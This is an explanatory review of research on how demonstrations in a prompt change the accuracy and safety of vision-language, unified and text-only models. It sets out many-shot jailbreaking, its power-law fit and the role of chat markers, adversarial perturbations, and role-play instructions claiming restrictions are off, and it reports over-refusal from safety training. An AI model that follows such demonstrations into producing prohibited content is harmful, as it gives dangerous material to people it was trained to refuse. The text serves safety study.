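# Few-shot demonstrations and unsafe outputs in multimodal models

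## What does it mean for examples in a prompt to make a model unsafe?

Multimodal models are AI systems that handle images as well as text. Some answer questions about a picture, some draw a picture from a description, and some do both. People often steer them by putting a few similar, answered questions before the real one, and the model tends to follow the pattern. Each worked example is called a demonstration. The number of demonstrations in a prompt is the shot count, written k, so a zero-shot prompt has none and an eight-shot prompt has eight.

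The safety worry comes from the same tendency to follow patterns. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware. If the demonstrations show an assistant answering requests of that kind, the model may answer the next one too. Researchers reported this for text-only language models in 2023 and have since looked for it in models that take images. Here, a set of demonstrations makes a model less safe if it leads the model to produce prohibited content that it would otherwise have withheld.

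### How the examples sit in the prompt

A harmless task shows how a prompt with examples is laid out. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of animals and asked how many legs each animal had. They had edited some of the pictures to change the number of legs, so a peacock might have three.

Their zero-shot prompt has a short system text, then the picture, then the question, with an instruction to give the number in curly brackets. The four-shot prompt puts four other animals between the system text and the real question, each with its own picture, the same question and the correct count. The eight-shot prompt puts eight there. The real question always comes last and has no answer attached, since the answer is what the model has to supply. In symbols, with I for an image, Q for a question and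 A for an answer, the prompt is

system text, (I₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (Iₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ), (I, Q).

The model receives one picture at zero shots, five at four shots and nine at eight. The wording of the question stays the same.

The choice of examples matters as well as their number. This task has five possible leg counts, and Wang and colleagues balanced the answers so that an eight-shot prompt shows every count at least once (a four-shot prompt has to leave one out). Otherwise, a model could raise its score just by repeating the most common answer. In their opening illustration, the model answers "2" for the three-legged peacock when given no examples, and "3" after seeing other animals with their legs correctly counted.

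A neural network's output depends on its input and its weights, which are numbers set during training. Only the input changed between those two answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights, and the change affects every later user until someone trains the model again. Demonstrations change only the input, so the old behaviour returns when they are removed. Researchers use the term in-context learning when a model changes its behaviour in response to demonstrations while its weights stay the same. In-context learning requires only a way to get material into the prompt, while fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a developer's training service.

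"Learning" may overstate what happened. Wang and colleagues take the corrected leg counts as evidence that the model could already count legs but had been relying on what it knew about peacocks. Examples helped less where the underlying ability was weak. The study did not cover safety, but demonstrations could plausibly cause harm in the same way, by making a model more likely to use what it already knows, even if they teach it nothing dangerous.

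An example in the prompt does not always affect the model's output. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested seven models on image captioning. They found that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) can make a model rely less on demonstrations. They also found that the models attended mostly to the text in the examples and made poor use of the pictures.

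### Which systems can take demonstrations

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. In the usual design, described in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connector converts those features into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Additional images lengthen the input, so in principle these models can receive demonstrations. In practice, they need training that prepares them to do so. Some older models, such as LLaVA-1.5, are designed for a single image with a question about it and do badly when a prompt contains several images.

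A standard text-to-image model has no way to take a demonstration, meaning an earlier request paired with the picture that answered it. Most of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears, guided by an encoded version of the written description. The input is a single description, and the model would treat any examples written into it as more things to draw. Some image generators also accept a reference picture, for editing for example, but that picture shows the model what to work on, not how an earlier request was answered. Plain text-to-image models can therefore only be used zero-shot.

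Unified multimodal models both read and produce text and images, so a demonstration can pair a written request with the picture that answers it. Zeng, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested demonstrations of this kind in *Can MLLMs Perform Text-to-Image In-Context Learning?* In one task, the prompt pairs colour words with pictures, for example "red" with a picture of a red car, and ends with the word "pink". A model that has picked up the pattern draws a pink car. The text never mentions cars, so the model can learn what to draw only from the pictures. Zeng and colleagues used two, four, six and eight demonstrations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniICL*, later gave unified models zero, one, two, four and eight demonstrations on tasks with text or image answers.

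*Show Me Examples* (2026) counts only a handful of unified models, which can reason over mixed text and images and also generate images, and names BAGEL and ILLUME+ as the strongest open-source ones. The question of whether demonstrations can make a model produce unsafe images therefore applies to far fewer systems than the question about unsafe text.

### Refusals and filters

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes two common ways to teach a model to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with the desired refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods can cause over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests.

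This training often produces quite simple behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes refusal training as teaching a binary choice between complying fully and declining. It calls the resulting behaviour brittle because the training focuses more on when to refuse than on what makes an output unsafe. OpenAI's alternative, used in GPT-5, trains the model to be as helpful as it can within limits on the content of the answer.

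*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) hypothesizes that refusal training maps a wide range of harmful prompts onto one nearly constant reply. In one test, models learned to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts about as quickly as they learned to give a fixed, unrelated reply. Both took roughly 100 training steps, and both carried over to harmful prompts left out of training. If the hypothesis is right, a refusal looks more like a reflex that training can instill quickly than a considered judgement. The paper's concern is that later fine-tuning can overwrite this reflex, so it is not direct evidence that a prompt can.

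Prompts may also make a model unsafe because a refusal is a matter of probability. The model computes how likely each possible continuation is, given everything in its context. Training has made an apology by far the most likely continuation after a bare harmful request, but eight examples of harmful requests with compliant answers push the model toward compliance. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its theory by assuming that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that safety training makes the harmful mode less probable without bringing its probability to zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether a handful of examples can overcome the training.

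A harmful demonstration pairs a harmful request with a response that answers it. A benign demonstration contains no harmful response. It may show ordinary help, as in the animal legs example, or a refusal. The classification depends on the response rather than the subject, so a violent photograph correctly labeled "violent" is a benign demonstration.

Unlike refusals, filters are separate programs around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several. A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator and can reject it. A second model, the monitor, checks all the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Demonstrations that mislead the generator don't necessarily mislead the monitor, but they could, because the monitor is also a multimodal model that takes the request as input.

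Filters also change what a safety figure measures. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images through the whole system. The system produced a safe image for 77.0% of the prompts, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a prohibited image that a user would have seen. The rate for the generator alone could be anywhere between 1.09% and about 23%, depending on how many of the blocked prompts would have produced a prohibited image. Studies of a bare model and studies of a finished product measure different things, so their numbers should not be compared directly.

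### Attack success rate, and two numbers that resemble it

The usual measure of unsafe output is the attack success rate. Researchers send a model N prohibited requests and pass each reply yᵢ to a judge J, which is a model, a classifier or a person that decides whether the reply is harmful. The attack success rate is the share that the judge marks as harmful:

ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[J(yᵢ) = true],

where 1[·] equals one if the statement in the brackets holds and zero if not. If 50 of 200 prohibited requests get harmful replies, the rate is 25%. Judges make mistakes, which adds an error of its own.

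Attack success rate is measured only on prohibited requests, so a rate of 25% does not mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations go wrong. The rate also gives every prohibited request the same weight, though most people would not consider them equally serious. One of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues use covers 13 forbidden scenarios, from malware and physical harm to unauthorised legal advice and political campaigning.

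Two other numbers are easy to mistake for this one. A single set of experiments by Zhang and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight vision-language model, includes all three.

| Quantity | What the test consists of | Figure from Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Harmless questions about pictures, diagrams and documents, averaged over eight benchmarks | 72.1 |
| Accuracy at recognising unsafe content | A balanced mix of harmful and harmless inputs for a classifier to sort | 97.2% |
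| Rate of unsafe outputs | Prohibited requests that follow eight harmful demonstrations with altered images | 57.65% |

The 97.2% comes from a small separate detector that Zhang and colleagues trained to flag risky inputs, not from Qwen3-VL-8B. But the numbers would measure different things even if one model had produced them all. If eight examples make a model better at sorting hateful images from harmless ones, that improvement in labeling doesn't show whether the model would write a hateful caption on request. Getting better at counting legs is even less relevant. A claim that "performance improved with eight examples" could refer to counting legs, labeling hateful images, or declining to write hateful captions, and only the last is about safety.

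The 57.65% also calls for caution because Zhang and colleagues added an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to alter the model's behaviour, to both the demonstrations and the final request. Even their zero-shot rate therefore reflects an attack, not what an ordinary user would see after typing a prohibited request.

### Who supplies the examples

The obvious source of demonstrations is the user, who can type them into the prompt or spread them over a conversation. Many programming interfaces also let the caller write the earlier turns, including the assistant's, so the model may never have produced its "previous answers". Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary who writes the context to get harmful output. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it is close to the worst case, so their rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for systems where the user controls less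 of the context.

A developer can put fixed demonstrations in a template that precedes every request, and users may never see it. Problems here are more likely to be accidental, such as a careless example that exposes every user to the wrong behaviour. The developer can also use demonstrations to protect against unsafe outputs. The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose leaves the user's material unchanged and inserts benign demonstrations after it, just before the final request.

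Demonstrations can also come from outside, when software looks up examples automatically or a user pastes in a document that contains some. For some of their tasks, Xu and colleagues used a program that scores each candidate example by how closely its picture and text resemble the new request, weighting the two equally, and then picks a set that is both relevant and varied. The examples came from a collection they had built and checked themselves. A company that used web pages or its users' uploads instead would be letting strangers write part of its prompts. Because the program selects by resemblance, a harmful request would tend to retrieve whichever harmful examples were most similar to it. Xu and colleagues tested usefulness, not safety, so how much this matters in practice is an open question.

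## How does ordinary accuracy change between zero and eight examples?

If a model gives more unsafe answers after eight examples, the cause could be their harmful content or simply the added length of the prompt. Extra material on any subject can make a model's answers more or less accurate. Tests on harmless tasks measure this general effect. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose the examples.

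### Examples that correct a wrong expectation

Wang and colleagues published the most careful recent test in October 2026. Across its five tasks, a model counts an animal's legs and names the colour of an animal, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. Each task has a short list of allowed answers. In 650 of the 1,160 main test images, the usual answer is correct, as with a pink flamingo or an eight-sided stop sign. The researchers edited the other 510 to make the usual answer wrong, as with a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign.

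Accuracy should improve about equally on ordinary and edited images if examples only show a model what form its answer should take, but mainly on edited images if examples make the model rely more on the picture. The researchers passed the ordinary images through the image generator that made the edits, so that the two groups would look alike in other respects.

They tested 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots. For each task and each number of shots above zero, they drew ten answer-balanced sets of demonstrations in advance, used the same ten sets for every question, and averaged the results. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B, which has 32 billion weights, counted legs correctly 53.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets. Some of that spread comes from randomness in the model's output, but a study with only one set of demonstrations could easily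 have gotten a result far from the average.

Accuracy in the Qwen3-VL family generally rose with the number of examples. The larger models improved more and were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. The paper plots accuracy at eight examples and gives exact figures for zero and 16. From zero to 16 examples, the 235B model gained 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The 4B and 8B models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited images, so the examples may mostly have taught them the answer format.

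Average accuracy can hide a loss on ordinary images. On the colour task, 16 examples raised the 32B model's accuracy on edited images from 70.0% to 96.7% but lowered it on ordinary ones from 91.7% to 87.9%. On leg counting, accuracy rose 32.6 points for edited animals and fell 7.0 points for normal ones. Wang and colleagues link the counting loss to the model's unreliable counting, which leads to errors once it stops relying on prior knowledge about dogs. Another possibility is that the demonstrations, about half of which showed edited images, made the model too likely to treat ordinary images as edited.

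The paper also reports gains for five model families at around 30 billion weights, from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL to 30.3 for Qwen3.5. Some of these gains look too high. Weighting the paper's task-by-task scores by the number of images gives InternVL3.5 38B a zero-shot accuracy of about 67%, compared with 52.4% in the summary. That would make its gain about 3 points instead of 18. The same calculation reduces the gain for Qwen2.5-VL 32B from 15.5 points to about 2, and for Qwen3.5 27B from 30 to about 20. The reported figures for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 are consistent with their task scores. All five families still improve, but InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL do so only slightly.

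Some small models became much less accurate with more examples. Asked to count plain circles, Qwen3.5 4B fell from 95.0% with no examples to 23.3% with sixteen, and Qwen2.5-VL 3B fell from 87.5% to 26.7%. On the main images, Qwen3.5 4B improved at four examples and then declined by sixteen. Wang and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families start to degrade at roughly 8 to 16 examples, so eight may be close to the best number for some models. They suggest that very long prompts could be responsible. Length is probably not the only cause, because Qwen3-VL turns each picture in this study into 256 tokens, so even 33 pictures come to fewer than 9,000, and current models handle much longer inputs.

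### What changes inside the model

To find out why the model's score improved, Wang and colleagues used probes that match each of a picture's tokens to the words its internal representation most resembles. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, some tokens matched "peacock" and others matched "leg". The researchers then measured attention, the weight a model gives each token while producing its answer.

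After 16 examples, all four models examined gave less attention to "peacock" tokens and more to "leg" tokens. In Qwen3-VL 32B, the average "peacock" token's share of the attention to the picture fell by 0.0029, and the average "leg" token's share rose by 0.0012. An even spread would give each token about 0.0039, so these shifts are sizeable.

Attention could shift without affecting the answer, so the researchers also intervened directly. When they gave the model no examples and blocked its answer from drawing on the "peacock" tokens, accuracy on leg counting rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of unrelated tokens instead lowered it to 28.2%. Sixteen examples with nothing blocked gave 54.4%. On the colour task, blocking worked better than examples, reaching 95.3% compared with 92.2%. When the researchers kept the 16 examples but blocked the "leg" tokens, accuracy on leg counting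 dropped to 24.3%.

Hiding the distracting part of the picture therefore has much of the same effect as giving examples. This supports the idea that the examples shift the model between abilities it already has. The evidence is weaker for direction and position, because those tasks have no single expected answer to hide, so the researchers had to block the tokens for the object itself instead.

Examples do little when a model lacks the ability a task requires. In one test, a model had to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animals to mislead it, after seeing examples with correct counts. The gains were erratic, and for some counts, such as 10 and 15, accuracy was lower than with no examples.

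### Voting and copying in older models

Earlier studies reported that examples with pictures help less than text-only ones. Wang and colleagues cite VL-ICL Bench, a 2024 collection of tasks for testing demonstrations, as one of these studies, but they object that some of these tests require little use of the images. For instance, if the examples label pictures of lions "dog", a model can solve the task by replacing the word "lion" with "dog".

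*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) looked for shortcuts of this kind, mainly in IDEFICS 9B, an open vision-language model. It compared randomly chosen demonstrations with ones that resembled the question, retrieved by comparing pictures and text. The closest match was placed just before the question.

One of their datasets was Hateful Memes, in which a model decides whether a captioned picture is hateful. The demonstrations show correct labels, so they are benign and show ordinary help. The supplement to *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* gives the accuracy at each shot count:

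| How the answer was produced | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with random examples | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| Model with similar examples | 60.5% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| Model with similar examples, half of them hateful | 54.6% | 56.1% | 58.3% | 57.7% |
| Vote among the similar examples, no language model | 63.0% | 63.4% | 62.4% | 60.2% |

With eight random examples, the model's accuracy on hateful memes is close to what guessing would achieve, about half right, so the examples taught it almost nothing about the task. Accuracy is much higher with similar examples, but the simple program in the last row does slightly better than the model at four and eight shots. The program takes a vote among the labels of the similar examples, giving closer matches more weight.

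The third row helps to explain this. Memes that resemble a hateful meme are often hateful themselves, so the mix of labels in the prompt reveals part of the answer. When the researchers made the two labels equally common, most of the advantage over random examples disappeared. In another test, they chose 16 examples by how closely their labels matched the correct answer. The model scored 100%, which it could do just by repeating the label it was shown. The pictures in the examples hardly mattered, since the eight-shot score without them was 62.8%.

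With no examples, the model scored 0.0% on the memes. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues gave no written instruction and counted an answer only if it matched the label exactly, so without examples the model could not know which words to use, and it may still have judged some memes correctly. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures, the score rose from 6.7 with no examples to 53.3 with four and 54.6 with eight. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first four examples, and much of it was probably due to the model learning the answer format.

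The order of the examples also affected accuracy. With eight examples, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.1% when the most similar meme came first instead of last. On picture questions, excluding those with yes-or-no answers, the model repeated the final example's answer word for word about 12% of the time. For captions, it did so 24% of the time with four examples and 4% with 32. If models treat requests as they treat memes, the mix of responses in a prompt and which one comes last could both affect safety, independently of the number of examples.

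In captioning, by contrast, the model did use the pictures in the examples. Its score on a standard measure of overlap with human-written captions rose from 93.0 with four random examples to 99.9 with eight. When the researchers paired the same captions with the wrong pictures, the score fell from 60.3 with four examples to 37.1 with eight.

### Which part of an example matters?

In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed one part of the demonstrations at a time. They removed the pictures, blanked them, added noise to them or moved them to the wrong example, and made similar changes to the questions and answers. They tested GPT-4o and six models without instruction tuning, which had 4 to 80 billion parameters.

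The effect of the examples' pictures and text on accuracy depended on the task. On several medical and general picture questions, changing the pictures made little difference, but changing the text lowered accuracy a lot. On a task that required reading specific entries off documents, removing the pictures lowered accuracy, sometimes below the zero-shot level. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, neither the pictures nor the text mattered much. Noisy pictures worked almost as well as clean ones.

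Two of the tests have scores for both zero and eight examples. In the first, the questions can't be answered from the picture, and the correct response is to say so. Eight random examples raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS from 0.6% to 61.4%, and that of GPT-4o from 28.2% to 33.4%. In the second, the model counts how often a letter appears in a word shown as an image. IDEFICS rose from 60.6% to 75.0% on this test, and GPT-4o from 77.4% to 91.4%.

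The best way to choose examples depends on the task. Examples with similar wording helped further with the unanswerable questions, bringing GPT-4o up to 46.6%. For counting letters, similarly worded examples were worse than random ones. OpenFlamingo 9B, another open model, scored 60.4% with random examples and 38.2% with the most similarly worded ones. The letters are in the picture, so matching the text of the question does not find useful examples.

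Xu and colleagues also tested examples that reversed the correct answers to yes-or-no questions about pictures. None of the models adopted the reversed rule from eight random examples, but the six smaller models did when the examples were chosen for similar wording, and their accuracy fell well below 50%. GPT-4o kept giving truthful answers. The researchers speculate that it inferred the rule but that its safety training kept it from stating falsehoods.

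When Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in 32 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B model's barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. This test differs from the reversed-rule test because shuffled answers follow no consistent rule. Still, a model that makes better use of good examples may also be easier to mislead with bad ones.

### Examples for drawing a picture

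Unlike the tests so far, which require an answer in words, CoBSAT, the benchmark behind the pink car in the previous section, requires a picture. To build a prompt for that task, Zeng and colleagues pick a hidden object, such as a car, from a list of ten and a few colours from another list of ten. A vision-language model then names the main object and colour in the picture that the system draws. The picture counts as correct only if both are right, so if the target is a pink car, a pink hat and a red car both fail.

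The benchmark has ten tasks like this one. Five hide the object, and the other five name the object but hide something else, such as its colour, style or background. Each task has 1,000 prompts at each shot count.

CoBSAT starts at two examples, which makes sense because with none, the whole prompt would be the word "pink". Nothing in that prompt indicates a car, so a model that drew a pink hat would have followed it correctly. Even a model that knew the list of ten objects would guess the right one only one time in ten. A rise in accuracy from zero to two examples would therefore show that the prompt now contained the request, but not whether the model had become better at drawing.

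The same problem affects one of Wang and colleagues' control tests, in which the model must name the colour of a "target shape" and only the examples show that the target is the circle. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose from 52.5% with no examples to 84.5% with sixteen. When the question named the shape, the model scored 100% both with no examples and with sixteen. The researchers warn against reading the 52.5% baseline as a measure of what the model can see.

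The image generators in the original CoBSAT study did poorly. The best, SEED-LLaMA, got 68% on the colour task above but far less on most others, and Emu and GILL stayed around or below 10%. Zeng and colleagues also asked models to describe the picture that should come next instead of drawing it. Averaged over the ten tasks, Gemini's descriptions were right 57.6% of the time with two examples and 72.9% with four. Gemini reached 87.2% with four examples when the researchers replaced the example pictures with written descriptions, so much of the difficulty lay in working out the pattern from pictures.

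Ma, Li and colleagues returned to the benchmark in January 2026 in *Think Bright, Diffuse Nice*. In their approach, a vision-language model reads the examples and writes a description, and a separate text-to-image model, FLUX, draws it. The image model still receives only a description, but the examples can now influence what that description contains.

| System | 2 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|
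| SEED-LLaMA, a unified model | 25.4% | 19.2% |
| InternVL3 8B writing for FLUX | 58.6% | 71.3% |
| The same pair with both of Ma and colleagues' additions | 68.3% | 76.9% |

SEED-LLaMA got worse with more examples, while the two-part systems improved. Ma and colleagues describe two common mistakes. A system may copy an object or detail from the examples instead of inferring what they have in common. Or it may default to what is typical, and draw a red apple when the prompt calls for a purple one. The second mistake is the peacock problem in a generated image.

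One addition is a sentence telling the model to focus on the final piece of text. The other changes how the model picks each word. It compares how likely each word is with and without the final request, then boosts the words that the request makes more likely. This keeps the examples from outweighing the request.

The wording of the instruction could even determine whether extra examples helped. The accuracy of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL fell from 44.7% at two examples to 35.3% at four with the original benchmark's instruction, but rose from 60.1% to 67.3% with the instruction that Ma and colleagues wrote. A drop in accuracy as examples are added may therefore be due to a badly worded prompt as much as to a limit of the model.

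### The cost of irrelevant examples

In most of these tests, the examples show the same task as the question. When a developer puts fixed examples in front of every request, the examples may not match the task. To measure the effect on accuracy, Zhang and colleagues added eight benign demonstrations to standard tests of picture understanding. The average score fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, from 72.1 to 70.4 for the 8B model, and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the 2B model. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the 30B model's score fell by 3.4 points.

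Zhang and colleagues blame an overloaded prompt, but refusals may also have played a part. They say that benign demonstrations reinforce safe behaviour, typically refusals, and warn that too many can make a model refuse too much. A score that combines wrong answers with needless refusals cannot separate the two.

The controls in the training-priors study isolate irrelevance better, because none of the examples contains a refusal. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 32B the same leg-counting questions each time and changed only the 16 demonstrations before them:

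| Demonstrations | Accuracy on leg counting |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with their legs counted | 54.4% |
| Flat shapes, counted | 43.5% |
| Animals, with their colour named | 34.6% |
| Animal questions and answers with blank pictures | 28.4% |
| Traffic signs, with their shape named | 25.2% |
| Flat shapes, with their colour named | 20.2% |

Counting examples raised accuracy even when they contained no animals. Most examples from other tasks lowered it, and the worst set cut it by more than a third. Every row but the first used the same number of examples, so that number alone is a poor predictor of how accuracy will change.

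The accuracy losses that Zhang and colleagues measured are also small compared with the safety effects. These models lost two or three points of ordinary accuracy with eight benign examples, while their attack success rates rose by about thirty points with eight harmful ones. General confusion from a longer prompt is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Eight examples are most likely to raise accuracy when they show the same task as the question and the model can do that task but fails to do it because the request is unclear or a strong expectation interferes. Accuracy stays roughly flat when the model already does well, or when the examples show the answer format but little else, as with random memes after the first four. It tends to fall when the examples come from a different task or contain wrong answers, and some small models lose accuracy even with good examples. The exact eight-shot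 scores come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the size of these effects in current models is less certain than their direction.

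## What had text-only models already shown?

Most studies of demonstrations and safety used text-only models. Wei and colleagues (2023) showed that a few harmful demonstrations could lead a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, even when the demonstrations and the request covered different subjects. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) then tried hundreds of harmful demonstrations in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Later studies disagree about whether the effect keeps growing with more demonstrations, which models it affects, and whether the demonstrations need to be harmful.

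### From five examples to 256

To get enough examples, Anil and colleagues generated them with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and formatted them as an earlier conversation between a user and an assistant. Some tests ended with a prohibited request, and others with a yes-or-no question from a personality test for traits such as psychopathy. In a third kind of test, the assistant insulted the user in the examples, and the final question was harmless.

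The main target was Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. Five demonstrations had no effect on it, while 256 worked consistently. On the prohibited requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to work on all five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The variety of the examples also mattered. When the final request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself.

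Anil and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training already worked against the short version of the attack and failed only against long prompts. This is less alarming than Wei and colleagues' result, and it suggests that eight examples would have little effect on a well-trained model.

### The power law

Counting harmful answers reveals nothing while the count stays at zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it never actually gave it. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which is large when the answer is unlikely and zero when it is certain. Its average over many requests followed a simple curve:

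average of −log P = C · k^(−α) + L,

where k is the shot count and C, α and L are constants fitted to the data. L is a floor that the curve approaches as k grows. If L is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log(−log P) = log C − α log k.

The intercept, log C, describes how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start. Strictly, it is the value at one demonstration, because the formula does not apply at zero, but the paper uses it to measure zero-shot safety. The slope depends on α and describes how quickly further demonstrations reduce that safety.

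Suppose, for illustration, that C is 8 and α is 0.5. The probability of the harmful answer is then about 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 13.5% after 16 and 37% after 64. Doubling C makes the harmful answer much less likely after a few examples, but an attacker can reach the original probability by using four times as many. Cutting α to 0.1 while keeping C at 8 is far more effective, lowering the probability after 64 examples from 37% to about 0.5%.

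Safety training mostly changed the intercept. Anil and colleagues refitted the curve at several points during supervised training and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few shots, but neither reduced α. According to the paper, more training of the same kind delays the attack without preventing it. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher α, so they picked up the harmful pattern faster.

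The same kind of curve fitted results on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions. This is some evidence that harmful demonstrations work through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without making the model worse at learning from useful examples.

The method is limited because P is the probability of one specific answer, word for word. P is close to the rate at which the model misbehaves on yes-or-no questions, but not on long answers, where P can rise just because the model has learned the style and layout of the examples.

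### A plateau, and a dispute about Llama

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, tested Vicuna-7B, Starling-7B and Meta's Llama models. Harmful demonstrations worked on Vicuna and Starling without any special preparation but failed on Llama. The demonstrations made harmful answers from Llama more likely, but the probability levelled off. Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were safe even with very many examples.

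The two results are closer than they look. In the formula above, a plateau occurs when L is greater than zero, because the probability then cannot rise above a fixed ceiling. The dispute is whether that ceiling is low enough to keep a model safe, which could differ between models.

A rival formula, from *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), also predicts a plateau. It treats the model as assigning a probability to each behaviour the prompt might call for and updating those probabilities with each example. Once one behaviour is nearly certain, more examples have almost no effect. On small models trained on artificial data, this formula and the power law fitted the full curves about equally well. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian one predicted the rest better, with an average error of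 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not reduce how readily the model learned it from examples. This result agrees with the findings of Anil and colleagues.

Llama has not been consistently safe, either. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B and found the model highly susceptible at 48 examples, though generally not at four. (They also report that training on such prompts can flatten the slope, contrary to Anil and colleagues.) The result depended heavily on layout. The model was vulnerable when the examples used its own markers for user and assistant turns, but the attack failed on three of the four datasets when the examples had to use imitation markers.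 Xhonneux and colleagues likewise got higher success rates on Vicuna and Starling by using the models' chat markers. In Anil and colleagues' tests, however, unusual layouts did not change the slope and, if anything, seemed to help the attack. Two studies that use the same model and number of examples can therefore get opposite results if their layouts differ.

### Harmless questions and dummy text

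Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, asked whether the examples had to be harmful. They tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained harmful question-and-answer pairs, ordinary helpful ones, a mixture of the two, essays, or "lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text. It ended with one of 50 prohibited requests, chosen because the models had refused them when asked plainly. GPT-4o judged the replies.

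When the prompt opened with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, eight harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 0.0% in all six main models. The rate stayed at or near zero until the prompt was very long. With 512 examples (128,000 tokens), it reached 92.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 78.0% for Llama-3.1-70B, 22.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.3% for Qwen2.5-72B. It remained at zero for the two smaller Llama models.

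Most of the other experiments opened with a different instruction, a role-play text that tells the model its restrictions are off. The rates at eight examples were then:

| Model | No examples | 8 harmful pairs | 8 ordinary helpful pairs | 8 dummy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.1% | 4.0% | 89.5% | 60.5% |
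| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8% | 28.6% | 58.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.0% | 15.0% |

Ordinary helpful pairs led to more harmful answers than harmful pairs did in five of the six models, and dummy pairs did so in all six. With a mixture of harmful and helpful pairs, Llama-3.1-70B's rate of harmful answers was 29.0%, between its rates for the two pure sets. Essays raised the same model's rate to 91.3% at about 8,000 tokens, but it fell back to 14.7% at the full length.

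Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the context matters most and that its content matters little. Their evidence is good at the longest lengths. When they filled a 128,000-token context with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, Llama-3.1-70B's rate was 88.3%, 84.8% and 80.0% respectively. The rate therefore fell by only 8.3 percentage points as the number of examples rose sixteenfold. Dummy prose of the same length gave a rate of 95.3%.

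The explanation fits short prompts badly. A single helpful example, about 245 tokens long, raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate from 3.0% to 83.0%. Length can't account for that increase or for the gap between 4.0% and 89.5% in the table, since the harmful and helpful examples were about equally long.

The role-play instruction probably explains much of this effect. Harmless examples may make a suspicious instruction look more normal, while harmful ones add to the signs of an attack. Kim and colleagues' results show that a jailbreak instruction that fails alone can succeed when harmless material follows it. They do not show that harmless examples weaken safety by themselves, because the team did not publish a run with harmless examples and the ordinary instruction.

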